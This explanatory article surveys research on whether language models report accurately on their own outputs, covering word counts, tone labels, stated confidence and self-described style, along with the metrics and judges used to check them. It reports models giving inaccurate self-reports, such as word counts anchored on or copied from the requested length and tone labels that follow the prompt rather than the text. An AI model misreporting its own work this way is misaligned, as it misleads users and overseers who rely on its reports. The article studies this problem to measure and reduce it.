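# Whether language models report accurately on their own outputs, and how to reward honest self-reports

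## What is a self-report, and how is its accuracy measured?

A language model is a program that writes text in response to other text, such as a question, an instruction or a document. A self-report is a statement the model makes about what it has just written, such as how long an essay is, how formal an email sounds or how likely an answer is to be right. Self-reports matter because readers often have little other information for judging the model's output. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users and other programs receive only the text a model generates and not its internal probabilities, so a stated confidence may be the only warning that an answer is unreliable. Researchers study how often self-reports are accurate and whether training can make them more so.

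Suppose a tenant asks a model for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, in under 200 words and without any threat of legal action. The model writes the letter, then reports that it has 180 words, is polite but firm, rates 8 out of 10 for quality, and follows both instructions. The model also gives a 90% chance that the facts in the letter are right, including a repair deadline from housing law.

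Each of these lines describes an attribute of the letter, but no single check works for all of them. A word counter can check length, once small conventions are settled, such as whether a hyphenated compound is one word or two. Tone and quality, such as whether the letter is "firm", are matters of judgment. In practice, that judgment comes from human raters, a second language model or a numerical comparison with other texts.

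The facts in the letter can be checked against an answer key, which here is the housing law and the tenant's own records, and in research is usually a set of questions with known answers. The model's stated probability can't be checked with one letter, because a deadline given with 90% confidence should turn out wrong one time in ten. Checking it takes many letters, to see whether about 90% of the claims given that probability are correct.

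How to check a model's claim that it followed instructions depends on the instructions. Suppose a model is asked to write a letter of at most 200 words that makes no legal threats, and it then reports that the letter is within the limit and that it followed the instructions. A word counter can check the length, but someone has to read the letter to decide whether "I will have to consider my options" is a legal threat. If the counter finds 212 words, that one mistake makes both self-reports false.

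Whatever the self-report is compared with (counter, rater, second model, answer key) is the external measure.

### How a model produces text, and what a reward does

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the prompt and everything written so far. The program picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps:

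p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the output. The self-report comes out of the same process. After the last line of the letter the model simply goes on writing, with the letter now part of the text it conditions on. Nothing in the procedure runs a word counter or opens a law book. The number 180 may reflect the actual letter, or it may only be the sort of number that tends to follow a request for fewer than 200 words, and the sentence looks the same in both cases.

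A model has two kinds of confidence in an answer. One is the probability it assigned to the answer's tokens, and the other is the figure it writes when asked how confident it is. Only the written figure is a self-report. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that either can be well calibrated when the other is not.

Models acquire these habits in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, in which developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and a second, post-training, in which they refine it. One post-training method is reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, some procedure gives it a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer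 is right. Developers can also reward self-reports, since they are outputs too. But training uses only the score, so if the external measure behind it is systematically wrong, the model can learn the error.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so a second language model, called a judge, often does the scoring. The judge receives a text and instructions, such as "rate the tone" or "say which of these two answers is better", and returns a score or a label. It usually doesn't see what the first model reported about the text.

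### Comparing a text with its description by embedding

An embedding offers a cheaper check that needs no opinion. It is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred to a few thousand, that represents the meaning of a text. An embedding model produces the list, and its developers have trained it so that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. To check a description of the boiler letter, a researcher would go through these steps:

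1. Encode the letter, which gives a list of numbers **a**.
2. Encode the model's description of it ("a polite but firm letter asking a landlord to repair a boiler"), which gives a list **b**.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between them: multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). A value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and 0 that they are at right angles.
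4. Compute the cosine between the same description and many other texts, and see whether the letter comes out on top.

The fourth step matters because a cosine of 0.6 means little by itself. Some embedding models give almost any two texts a high cosine, while others produce a wider range of values. The cosine between a description and its own text is informative when it is higher than the description's cosine with other texts. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) applies this test to groups of texts. A language model described each group, and an accurate description should have its highest cosine with the centre of its own group. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) calls cosine the most common way to compare the embeddings of two sentences.

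The method is good at measuring topic and overall similarity, and it can also measure how varied a collection of texts is. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 102 people and a range of language models standard creativity tests, including one that asks for unusual uses of a book, a fork or a hammer. They embedded each respondent's answers and took the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine, between every pair of respondents. The average distance was 0.459 among seven models from different developers and 0.738 among people. By their scoring, the models' lists of uses were about as original as the people's, but they resembled one another more. A model could hardly detect this resemblance from its own list, which is one reason to want an external measure.

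Part of that gap comes from wording, because the models' answers had more words in common. An earlier prompt that drew longer answers lowered their average distance to 0.427. When Wenger and Kenett kept only single-word answers, the distances became 0.708 and 0.850, so about half of the gap disappeared.

The method is weakest on facts. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) built 83,263 sets of three texts: an original, a near-copy with one fact changed, and a rewrite in other words that kept every fact. In one set, the original concerns particles moving near a magnesium surface, and the near-copy changes magnesium to beryllium. On 8,327 sets held back for testing, a small embedding model placed the false near-copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases. The average cosine with the original was 0.99 for the near-copies and 0.83 for the rewrites. The test is harsh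 because the rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals, and one changed word had to lower the similarity more than the differences in length and wording did. But a description also differs from its text in length and wording, so the same difficulty arises when comparing those two. Training the embedding model on such examples raised the share of correct orderings from 0.42% to only 29.37%.

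Negation causes a similar problem. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about university grants has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its negation, but 0.96 with a version that adds two words of emphasis. In *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most general-purpose embedding models failed to score a paraphrase of a headline much higher than the headline's negation. A description saying that the letter threatens legal action would therefore probably score about as well as one saying that it does not.

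Embeddings contain information about tone, but the cosine between them barely reflects it. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, used eleven embedding models from 2021 to 2026 to compare pairs of sentences that shared a sentiment, positive or negative, with pairs that did not. The average cosines differed by only 0.003 to 0.064. Yet a simple classifier trained on the same embeddings identified the sentiment with up to 91.3% accuracy. Moghadasi's explanation is that sentiment accounts for a few percent of the variation between embeddings, while a cosine combines all of that variation.

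As Moghadasi acknowledges, the small differences need careful interpretation because their size depends on how close together a model places its text embeddings, and even topic produced differences of no more than 0.08. A ranking test is more informative, and in one, the embedding model with the best classifier result ranked sentences by their cosine similarity to a given sentence. It scored 64.3 out of 100 for putting those with the same sentiment first, compared with about 50 for a random order. A researcher who wants to check "polite but firm" with embeddings should therefore train a classifier on them rather than rely on cosine similarity.

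### From single checks to accuracy figures

Checking a single letter shows only whether the model's report on that letter was right. To measure how accurately a model reports in general, researchers compare many self-reports, each with its own external measure. The statistic they use to summarise the results depends on the kind of attribute being reported.

Mean absolute error is the natural measure for counts. It is the average size of the gap between the reported number and the true one, whether the report is too high or too low. If a model reports 180, 150 and 200 words for letters that are 212, 140 and 206 words long, the gaps are 32, 10 and 6, and the mean absolute error is 16 words.

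Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. It suits quality grades, where the scale is arbitrary, but it does not detect a constant difference between the two sets. If a model grades each of its texts exactly two points higher than the judge does, the correlation is perfect, though the mean absolute error is two points. A study that reports only correlations can therefore miss that a model overrates all its texts by the same amount.

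Labels such as "gentle" or "stern" call for a count of agreements, and here the raw percentage can mislead badly. Cohen's kappa corrects it for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement to expect if each rater used its labels as often as it does but without regard to the text. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance level and negative below that. Suppose a model and a judge each label 100 texts, and each calls 85 of them gentle:

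| | Judge: gentle | Judge: not gentle | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model: gentle | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Model: not gentle | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The model and the judge agree on 70 of the 100 texts, all of them gentle, so pₒ is 0.70. By chance both would say "gentle" in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of cases and "not gentle" in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so pₑ is 0.745. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about −0.18. Despite the 70% agreement, the model recognised none of the 15 texts that the judge found not gentle. A model that always answered "gentle" would have agreed with the judge on 85 texts, and its kappa would be 0. *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion* (2026) reports a similar result for one model's tone labels, with 70.4% agreement and a kappa of −0.102.

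Kappa is unstable when one label dominates, as here. If the model had recognised 3 of the 15 texts, with the totals unchanged, agreement would have risen only to 76%, but kappa would have jumped to about +0.06. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) calls this the kappa paradox. Chance agreement comes close to observed agreement, so a small change in either one changes kappa a lot. The full table is more informative than agreement or kappa alone.

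The percentage also depends on which items are counted. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges against human labels and report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between pairs of answers, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the drop to chance agreement, but their percentage excludes comparisons that human raters called a tie. They describe the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) as balanced. If so, chance agreement would be about a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Most of the drop must therefore come from something else, and the excluded ties are the most likely source.

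Measuring the accuracy of stated probabilities takes two statistics. One is expected calibration error, which measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model states 90% confidence that the facts are right in each of 50 letters, and they are right in 35. For another 50 letters it states 60% confidence, and the facts are right in 30. The first group is off by 20 points and the second by none, so the expected calibration error is 0.10.

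AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher stated confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for perfect separation. In the example with the letters, it is about 0.55, counting ties as half a win. The model's confidence there is off by only ten points on average, but it barely helps identify which letters to distrust.

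*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model which always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has a calibration error of zero, even though it gives right and wrong answers the same score. Conversely, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a model can inflate all its confidences by the same amount without changing its AUROC. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalizes both faults. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a truthful probability gets the best expected score.

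Another weakness of calibration error is that it depends on how the researcher chooses the groups, which papers seldom justify. All three measures also require each answer to be marked right or wrong, which is easy for a sum but hard for a letter in which four of five factual claims are true. Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

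### When the external measure is wrong

Each of these statistics treats the external measure as the truth. This is reasonable for a word counter, but it is an assumption for judged attributes. A good deal of evidence on creativity shows that this assumption can fail badly. If a model reports that its story is original, the two convenient checks are an embedding distance and a judge.

The best-known distance test is the Divergent Association Task, which psychologists designed for people. It asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible and scores the average cosine distance between them. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, gave it and three related tests to 55 language models and compared the scores with seven benchmarks of creative work. The noun test correlated with three creative writing benchmarks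 at 0.49, 0.76 and 0.61, and the link held after they controlled for general ability. But none of the four tests significantly predicted how varied a model's answers are to the same open question, asked repeatedly. For the noun test, those correlations were 0.30 and 0.06.

This may be because a model can produce one very diverse list and then repeat it almost unchanged. GPT-5.4, the top scorer, included the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. A high score also does not require a language model. A simple greedy algorithm that works directly on embedding distances scored 94.1, while people averaged 78.4 and models averaged 81.1.

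The favourable result for creative writing also rests partly on the judgments of language models, which scored the two writing benchmarks with the higher correlations. The benchmark with a correlation of 0.49 used the votes of human users. The distance between words also doesn't measure whether they suit any purpose, so *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) counts their distance only if they fit a given cue word.

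Embedding measures of novelty sometimes match human judgment. In *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025), a human labeller agreed with the measure about which answer was more novel in 83% of 149 pairs. The answers came from two versions of one small model on one set of questions, and the paper warns that the measure and human judgment may differ in other settings. For computer code, *CreativeBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.78 between expert rankings and a score that multiplies quality by novelty, where novelty is partly measured with embeddings. It seems that an embedding measure needs to be checked against human judgment for each new task.

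Judges did no better on creativity in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The study used texts labelled creative or uncreative, including 150 stories by people and 150 by language models, and 513 accepted and 513 rejected papers from a machine-learning conference. One judge's scores for the papers' contribution correlated at 0.159 with human reviewers' scores, and the highest correlation for any judge on any aspect was 0.234. Cut-offs on the judge's scores correctly classified 51% of stories and 54% of papers as creative or uncreative, where guessing gives 50%. Across three runs on the same text, the judge's verdicts were consistent only 40% of the time. On a third set of texts, solutions to practical problems, changing the question from "is the solution conventional?" to "unconventional?" produced contradictory verdicts in about 20% of cases. An embedding-based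 novelty score, tried as an alternative, averaged 0.402 for both conventional and unconventional solutions.

The 51% figure understates how well the judge distinguished human stories from machine-written ones. Stories had to score at least 4 out of 5 on both logic and originality to pass, and only 3 of the 300 did, all written by people. The judge gave human stories an average of 2.69 and machine-written ones 2.02, but the cut-off discarded most of that difference. The labels are also a rough measure of creativity. A text was labelled "creative" if a person wrote it or a conference accepted it, and when annotators picked the more creative text from sample pairs, they agreed with the label 73% of the time. The low correlations and unstable verdicts are better evidence against the judge, though they come from models that newer ones have since surpassed.

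Newer judges do well when a question has a right answer. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875 on questions with objectively correct answers and 0.489 on the human preferences in MT-Bench. Part of that difference may again come from ties, but it fits the pattern of judges being better at judging correctness than at predicting human preferences. The study also found that a judge can be consistent but biased. Two judges gave almost the same verdicts on repeated runs while favouring an answer for its position in the prompt. For one of them, Qwen 3 8B, the answer in the favoured position won about 69% of the time. Neither repeating the measurement nor comparing a self-report with the biased judge would reveal this bias. A judge can also be biased in how it assesses the attribute itself, as when it treats length as verbosity.

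If the model gives its boiler letter 8 out of 10 and a judge gives it 5, the disagreement alone does not show that the model is at fault. The model may have overrated the letter, or the judge may have been too strict or reacted to something other than quality. The two may also have applied different standards to a question that had no precise answer.

Researchers can narrow this down by testing the judge first. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), several models discuss a question, and each labels its own reply with one of four levels, from strong agreement to strong disagreement. A judge from a different model family then labels the same reply without seeing the self-report. Before relying on this judge, the researchers had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, label 50 of the replies. It matched the first judge on 44 (kappa 0.83). One of the researchers also reviewed the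 first judge's labels and agreed with 43 (kappa 0.80). Those are good figures for a judged attribute, but they leave six or seven labels in fifty open to dispute. A model whose self-reports differ from such a judge's labels one time in eight therefore agrees with the judge about as often as a second careful reader would.

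## Can models report how long their text is?

Length is the easiest attribute to check, because a program can count words without a judge. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models, from GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro down to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It used 60 writing prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, and asked for lengths from 128 to 8,192 words. Each prompt also told the model to end its response with the number of words it had actually written, "rather than the instructed target". A program then counted the words, or the characters for Chinese, and compared the count with the number the model reported.

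Most models wrote too much when the requested length was short and too little when it was long. The word counts they reported fell between the requested and actual lengths, so they reported too few words after overshooting a short target and too many after falling short of a long one.

Zhang and colleagues plot these results without giving each model's average error, but errors on their main benchmark can be large. When the prompt asked for exactly 8,192 words, GPT-4o's English texts averaged about 980 words, which is 88% too short. If GPT-4o then reported a length close to the one requested, its report would be more than eight times the real count. Fifteen of the 26 models averaged no more than half the requested length.

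Suppose a user asks for 1,000 words and the model writes 600. A model that counted its words with random errors would report 550 about as often as 650, while one that copied the number from the prompt would report 1,000. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, seems to have copied, since its reports matched the instruction even when its text did not. Most of the other models reported lengths between the real one and the requested one, such as 850 in this example. Their reports contain some information about the real length but are biased towards the request, an effect called anchoring.

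The requested length is a reasonable guess at the actual length if a model usually writes close to what was asked. The guess fails when the text misses the target, which is when a reader would most want to know the real count. Researchers also use a word-count task to test confessions, which are separate reports from a model on how its answer fell short.

When a model hits its target length, the test can't show whether it counted its words or repeated the target, because both give the same number. This makes the best results hard to interpret. o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave some of the most accurate reports, but they were also among the best at writing to an exact length. o3-mini scored 75.4 out of 100 on that task, where most models scored below 60. Zhang and colleagues infer that keeping track of length helps a model to control it. That may be right, but a model that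 reliably writes about 1,000 words on request will look accurate even if it only repeats the number. Anchoring on the target also doesn't explain every error. It should produce reports that are too high when a text falls short of a long target, but o1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently reported fewer words than they had written.

A further experiment tested whether models could keep a running count by having them insert a marker after every 100 words. At short and moderate lengths, most kept the gaps close to 100. In longer texts some drifted, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left gaps of 50 to 800 words, while o3-mini and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed accurate throughout. A model with accurate markers could count them and multiply by 100, so a poor final report does not prove that the model has no way to track length. The same Claude model sometimes wrote a draft in its reasoning,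 counted the words and revised, which helped somewhat with short targets but failed with long ones.

### Estimating length without a target to copy

One way to remove the anchor is to give a model the text it has written and ask it to estimate the length. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three small open models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote 1,000 summaries of US government reports, at random target lengths between 100 and 400 tokens. All three estimated the token counts of their short summaries fairly well, but their mean absolute error rose with length. The pattern was the same when they estimated length in words or sentences. *TASE* (2025) found a similar decline in accuracy in most models, both for counting the tokens in a sentence and for writing to a set length.

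An absolute error that rises with length does not by itself show that a model is worse at estimating longer texts, since a model that is always 10% off will miss by 10 tokens on a 100-token text and by 40 on a 400-token text. The errors do show that these models don't count exactly.

In LIFEBENCH, the model reports the length of its text in the same response, with the requested number still in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues give the summaries back to the model in a new request and ask it to measure them, so the errors mostly reflect how well it measures. This is closer to asking any reader how long a document is. A model could do well on this test and still give a count biased toward the requested number at the end of its next essay. Running both tests on the same texts would show how much of the error comes from that bias.

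Tan, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Can I understand what I create?*, asked seven models to write paragraphs of 50 to 149 words and then, in a separate run, asked how many words each paragraph had. GPT-4 scored 0.03 out of 1, and the other six scored 0.00 or 0.01. But an answer counted as correct only if it equalled the number of words originally requested, so the score mixes writing errors with counting errors. If GPT-4 wrote 60 words when asked for 56 and then correctly counted 60, it failed. The models are also long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest.

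*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, o4 Mini and DeepSeek R1, on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes thousands of moves at its hardest. After each attempt, the model estimated how many tokens its solution had required. The estimates averaged about 24% too high in attempts where the model's reasoning included statements that the task would exceed its token limit, and about 19% too low in all other attempts.

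Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating the work leads models to give up early. Giving up early could also cause the overestimate, since a model that stops after a few hundred tokens may answer the question about the solution's length by estimating the whole solution, including the part it never wrote. High and low estimates can cancel out in averages like these, so a single estimate may be off by much more than 24%.

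### Why counting is hard for a language model

Reporting length is difficult partly because models read and write tokens, and the number of tokens per word varies. Even a model that tracked its token count perfectly would need to convert it to report a word count. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), Norwegian answers were 20% shorter than English ones in words but 31% longer in tokens. That is about 1.4 tokens per word in English and 2.4 in Norwegian with the tokenizer used there.

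Tokenization may not fully explain why models miss length targets. If it did, they should hit token targets more easily than word targets. But in Xiao and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B's summaries missed word targets by an average of 33 words and token targets by 109 tokens, or roughly 75 English words. Qwen3-8B did better with tokens, missing token targets by 52 tokens and word targets by 61 words. Llama's result may reflect its training text, since people often mention how many words a document has and rarely how many tokens.

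Reporting length is also difficult because a count depends on everything written so far, and ordinary prose does not record it anywhere. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, isolated this problem by asking 205 models without tools for the exact number of items in strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas. They recorded the length up to which each model was right more often than wrong. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89.

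Accuracy usually stayed near perfect up to the limit and then collapsed. Beyond the limit, many wrong answers were off by a round amount, such as exactly 100, or were round numbers regardless of the true count. The format also affected how high models could count. One frontier model counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs did. Turning on reasoning made no difference for the median model across 77 comparisons, although it used 224 times as many tokens.

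A model that reasons before answering should find it easier to count the words in a letter than a string of identical items, because the words differ and it can write them out with a number beside each. A model that answers immediately can't do this. When Dai and Fan mixed the items to be counted with others, six open models answering immediately were right only 10% to 48% of the time, though they had easily handled the same counts in uniform strings.

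Models do contain some information about length internally. In the same six models, Dai and Fan could estimate the count from the network's internal activity with a simple linear formula. Past a model's counting limit, this signal still rose with the true count in the early layers but fell in the last layer. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, used the same kind of formula on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict how many tokens of a response remained. The predictions beat statistical baselines, and they jumped by more than 70 tokens on average when a model wrote "Wait" and began to reconsider. Remaining length is a different quantity from length so far, but both results suggest that a model can write a wrong count while its network contains better information about length.

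### What an external counter changes

Xiao and colleagues also tried giving the model a running count of its length. Their program pauses the model after each sentence, counts the text so far and inserts the result in a short tag, which the prompt explains. The model then continues writing with the count in its context. With Qwen3-8B summarizing government reports at targets of 100 to 400 words, the average difference from the target fell from 60.6 words to 21.2. The share of summaries within ten words of the target rose from 6% to 48%, and a judge's quality score barely changed, from 4.95 to 4.93.

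The remaining 21 words are roughly the length of a sentence, perhaps because the count arrives only at sentence ends. The counter did not help in every case. With the counter alone, Qwen3-4B's average miss against token targets rose slightly, from 58 to 61 tokens, but adding a worked example to the prompt brought it down to 26. On general questions, some models reached the target length but gave worse answers. Further training on examples with inserted counts largely fixed this and also taught the models to call the counter themselves.

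These figures measure how well the models kept to a length, not how well they reported it. But once the text contains running counts, a model can report its length just by copying the last count and adding the few words written since. A model that can run code could also report the length accurately by having a program count the finished text, but that wouldn't show how well the model itself can estimate length.

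A token count for only part of a text still helps models estimate its full length. *Context Language Models* (2026) had three models estimate the lengths of 50 long prompts. GPT-5.4's estimates were the closest, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. Inserting a token count a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through improved the estimates, and the later the count appeared, the more it helped.

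### Keeping to a limit without counting

For the newest models, the evidence concerns whether they keep to a length rather than whether they report it correctly. *MA-Bench* (2026) asked for planning documents of at most 3,000 words and counted what came back. At medium reasoning effort the results were:

| Model | Documents | Average words | Over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 | 2,034 | 0 |
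| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 2,090 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 2,333 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50 | 2,811 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 3,654 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 | 5,239 | 30 |

A content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's documents, which lowers its average. GPT-6 Astra clearly responded to the limit, since it averaged 7,084 words without one. But its longest document with the limit had only 2,504 words, so it could have stayed under 3,000 without counting. In LIFEBENCH, GPT-4o scored 97.0 out of 100 when the prompt set an upper limit and 49.1 when it asked for an exact length. A model's claim to have stayed under 3,000 words can therefore be true even if the model didn't count. For Claude Opus 5, the same claim would have been false nine times in ten.

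### Readability

Readability can also be computed, usually from a few simple counts. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

To report this grade accurately, a model would need three counts, including one of syllables, which do not line up with tokens. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can write to a grade, though they did not ask the models to report one. They averaged four formulas of this kind and requested passages at five levels of difficulty. GPT-5 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash hit the right range only 21% to 32% of the time. Their passages also missed the requested length by 7% to 12% on average, even though the program retried texts that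 were far too short or too long.

Zhou and colleagues then used a program to do the checking. It computed the grade, had the model edit words or sentences, and kept an edit only if it moved the grade closer to the target and preserved the facts. This brought 92.5% to 98.8% of passages into range, usually within two rounds. The comparison is not quite fair, because the editing runs started from existing passages and one of the three models was different, but the improvement was just as clear for the two models used in both tests. Zhou and colleagues kept the model's opinion of its own text out of the decision because, they argued, a model checking itself adds a second unreliable step to the first.

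## Can models describe the tone and style of their text?

A program can't count tone the way it counts words, so checking a model's report on tone requires a judge, a classifier or a person. A model may label the text it has just written ("this message is gentle") or describe its usual style ("I tend to add disclaimers"), and it could do one well and the other badly. It has the text it is labeling in its context, but it normally can't see past conversations, so it has to describe its usual style from what it learned in training.

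The best evidence on labels is a study of warnings to drivers, and the best on usual style is a questionnaire that 25 models answered.

### Labelling the tone of a single message

Keito Inoshita, in *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion*, had GPT-5-mini and four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters write short warnings to drivers. Each prompt stated a risk level and described the traffic, the car's movement, and the driver's emotion and behaviour. The model wrote at most 15 words and labelled its own message gentle, warning or urgent. GPT-5 then chose one of the same three labels for each message, seeing only its text.

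The table gives the results for 213 driving situations. Its last column follows from the other two by the kappa formula.

| Model | Agreement with judge | Kappa | Agreement expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | −0.102 | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.4% | 0.000 | 48.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 0.246 | 96.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.8% | −0.047 | 73.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.7% | 0.071 | 46.9% |

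Llama and the judge agreed on 207 of the 213 messages, only about two more than expected by chance. Llama's positive kappa is therefore weak evidence for Inoshita's conclusion that its labels can be trusted without a judge. Inoshita bases this conclusion on Llama being the only model with a positive kappa, but GPT-5-mini's is also positive, though small.

Only one breakdown of those messages fits the published figures. Llama and the judge both chose the same common label, almost certainly "gentle", on 206 messages and the same rarer label on one. On the other six, one of the two chose the common label every time, while the other chose a rarer one. The one that kept to the common label on those six therefore used a rarer label only once in the whole test. If it had chosen the common label that time too, kappa would have been 0.

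A program that always printed "gentle" would have matched the judge on at least 206 messages, so the test can't show whether Llama would correctly describe a harsher message it had written.

The other models may have based their labels on the situation's risk level instead of the message's tone. Their instructions told them to match urgency to the risk level, but also to prefer suggestions to commands. A model could try to satisfy both by writing a soft message and calling it a warning because the risk was medium. The risk was low in 100 of the 213 situations. If a model called its message gentle only in those, and the judge found every message gentle, they would agree 47% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-5-mini had results close to this. Qwen2.5-14B's kappa of zero also fits a judge that gave every message the same label.

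There is similar evidence from a further experiment, in which Inoshita gave the models a wrong emotion for the driver. Qwen2.5-14B's messages stayed very close to the originals, at 0.939 out of 1 on a measure of text similarity, but its label for tone or risk changed in 46.5% of cases. Inoshita interprets this as a failure to adjust the labels, but it looks more like the labels changed with the prompt while the text stayed much the same. The evidence is incomplete, because the 46.5% includes cases in which only the risk label changed, and similarity scores tend to be high for such short texts. A better test would be to show the model its message in a new conversation, without the risk level, and ask for the label again.

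If this explanation is right, the error resembles the one with word counts, where models reported something close to the length in the prompt.

### How far to trust a judge on tone

GPT-5 alone assigned the tones in the driver study, and no person checked them. Other evidence on whether judges classify tone as people do is mixed. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), which compares judgments of short stories, people agreed with one another on tone 84.6% of the time, and a judge agreed with people 81.7% of the time. On style, the figures were 89.3% and 91.7%. By this measure, the judge is about as good as another person, but, as with Llama, raw agreement can be high simply because one answer is common.

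Judges did worse on emotion. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three models and three people checked the emotions assigned to 1,350 passages. All three models agreed on 85.2% of passages, but their majority verdict matched the people's majority on only 58.1%. When the models were unanimous, the match rose to 65.8%. The sample was hard, since a model-based filter had rejected half the passages, and the people were unanimous on not much more than 58%. Still, the models agreed with one another far more than they agreed with people, so adding more model judges would not have fixed the problem.

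### Describing a general style

Models have distinct styles that they could describe. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers identified which model had written a response, even after another model had translated it into Chinese. They were less accurate on one-paragraph summaries of the responses but still did better than chance. A judge model that compared pairs of responses described ChatGPT's responses as detailed and engaging, and Claude's as plainer and limited to key points.

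Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether models' descriptions of themselves match how they write. Earlier studies had mostly used personality tests designed for people, so a poor match might only have meant that the questions didn't suit language models. Contreras instead wrote 240 statements about typical chatbot behaviour, such as "I tend to end responses with a caveat or disclaimer". Models from 17 developers rated how well each statement described them, giving 30 ratings per statement, each in a new conversation. A statistical analysis then grouped 100 of the statements into five tendencies.

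To see how the models actually behaved, Contreras collected 100 responses from each one to 20 everyday prompts, including a question about when the Roman Empire fell and a request for the opening of a fairy tale. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the 2,500 responses, except those from models made by their own developers. In addition, 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models:

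| Tendency | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (leaving judgment to the user) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (caution, refusals) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (originality, firm opinions) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (unrequested additions) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

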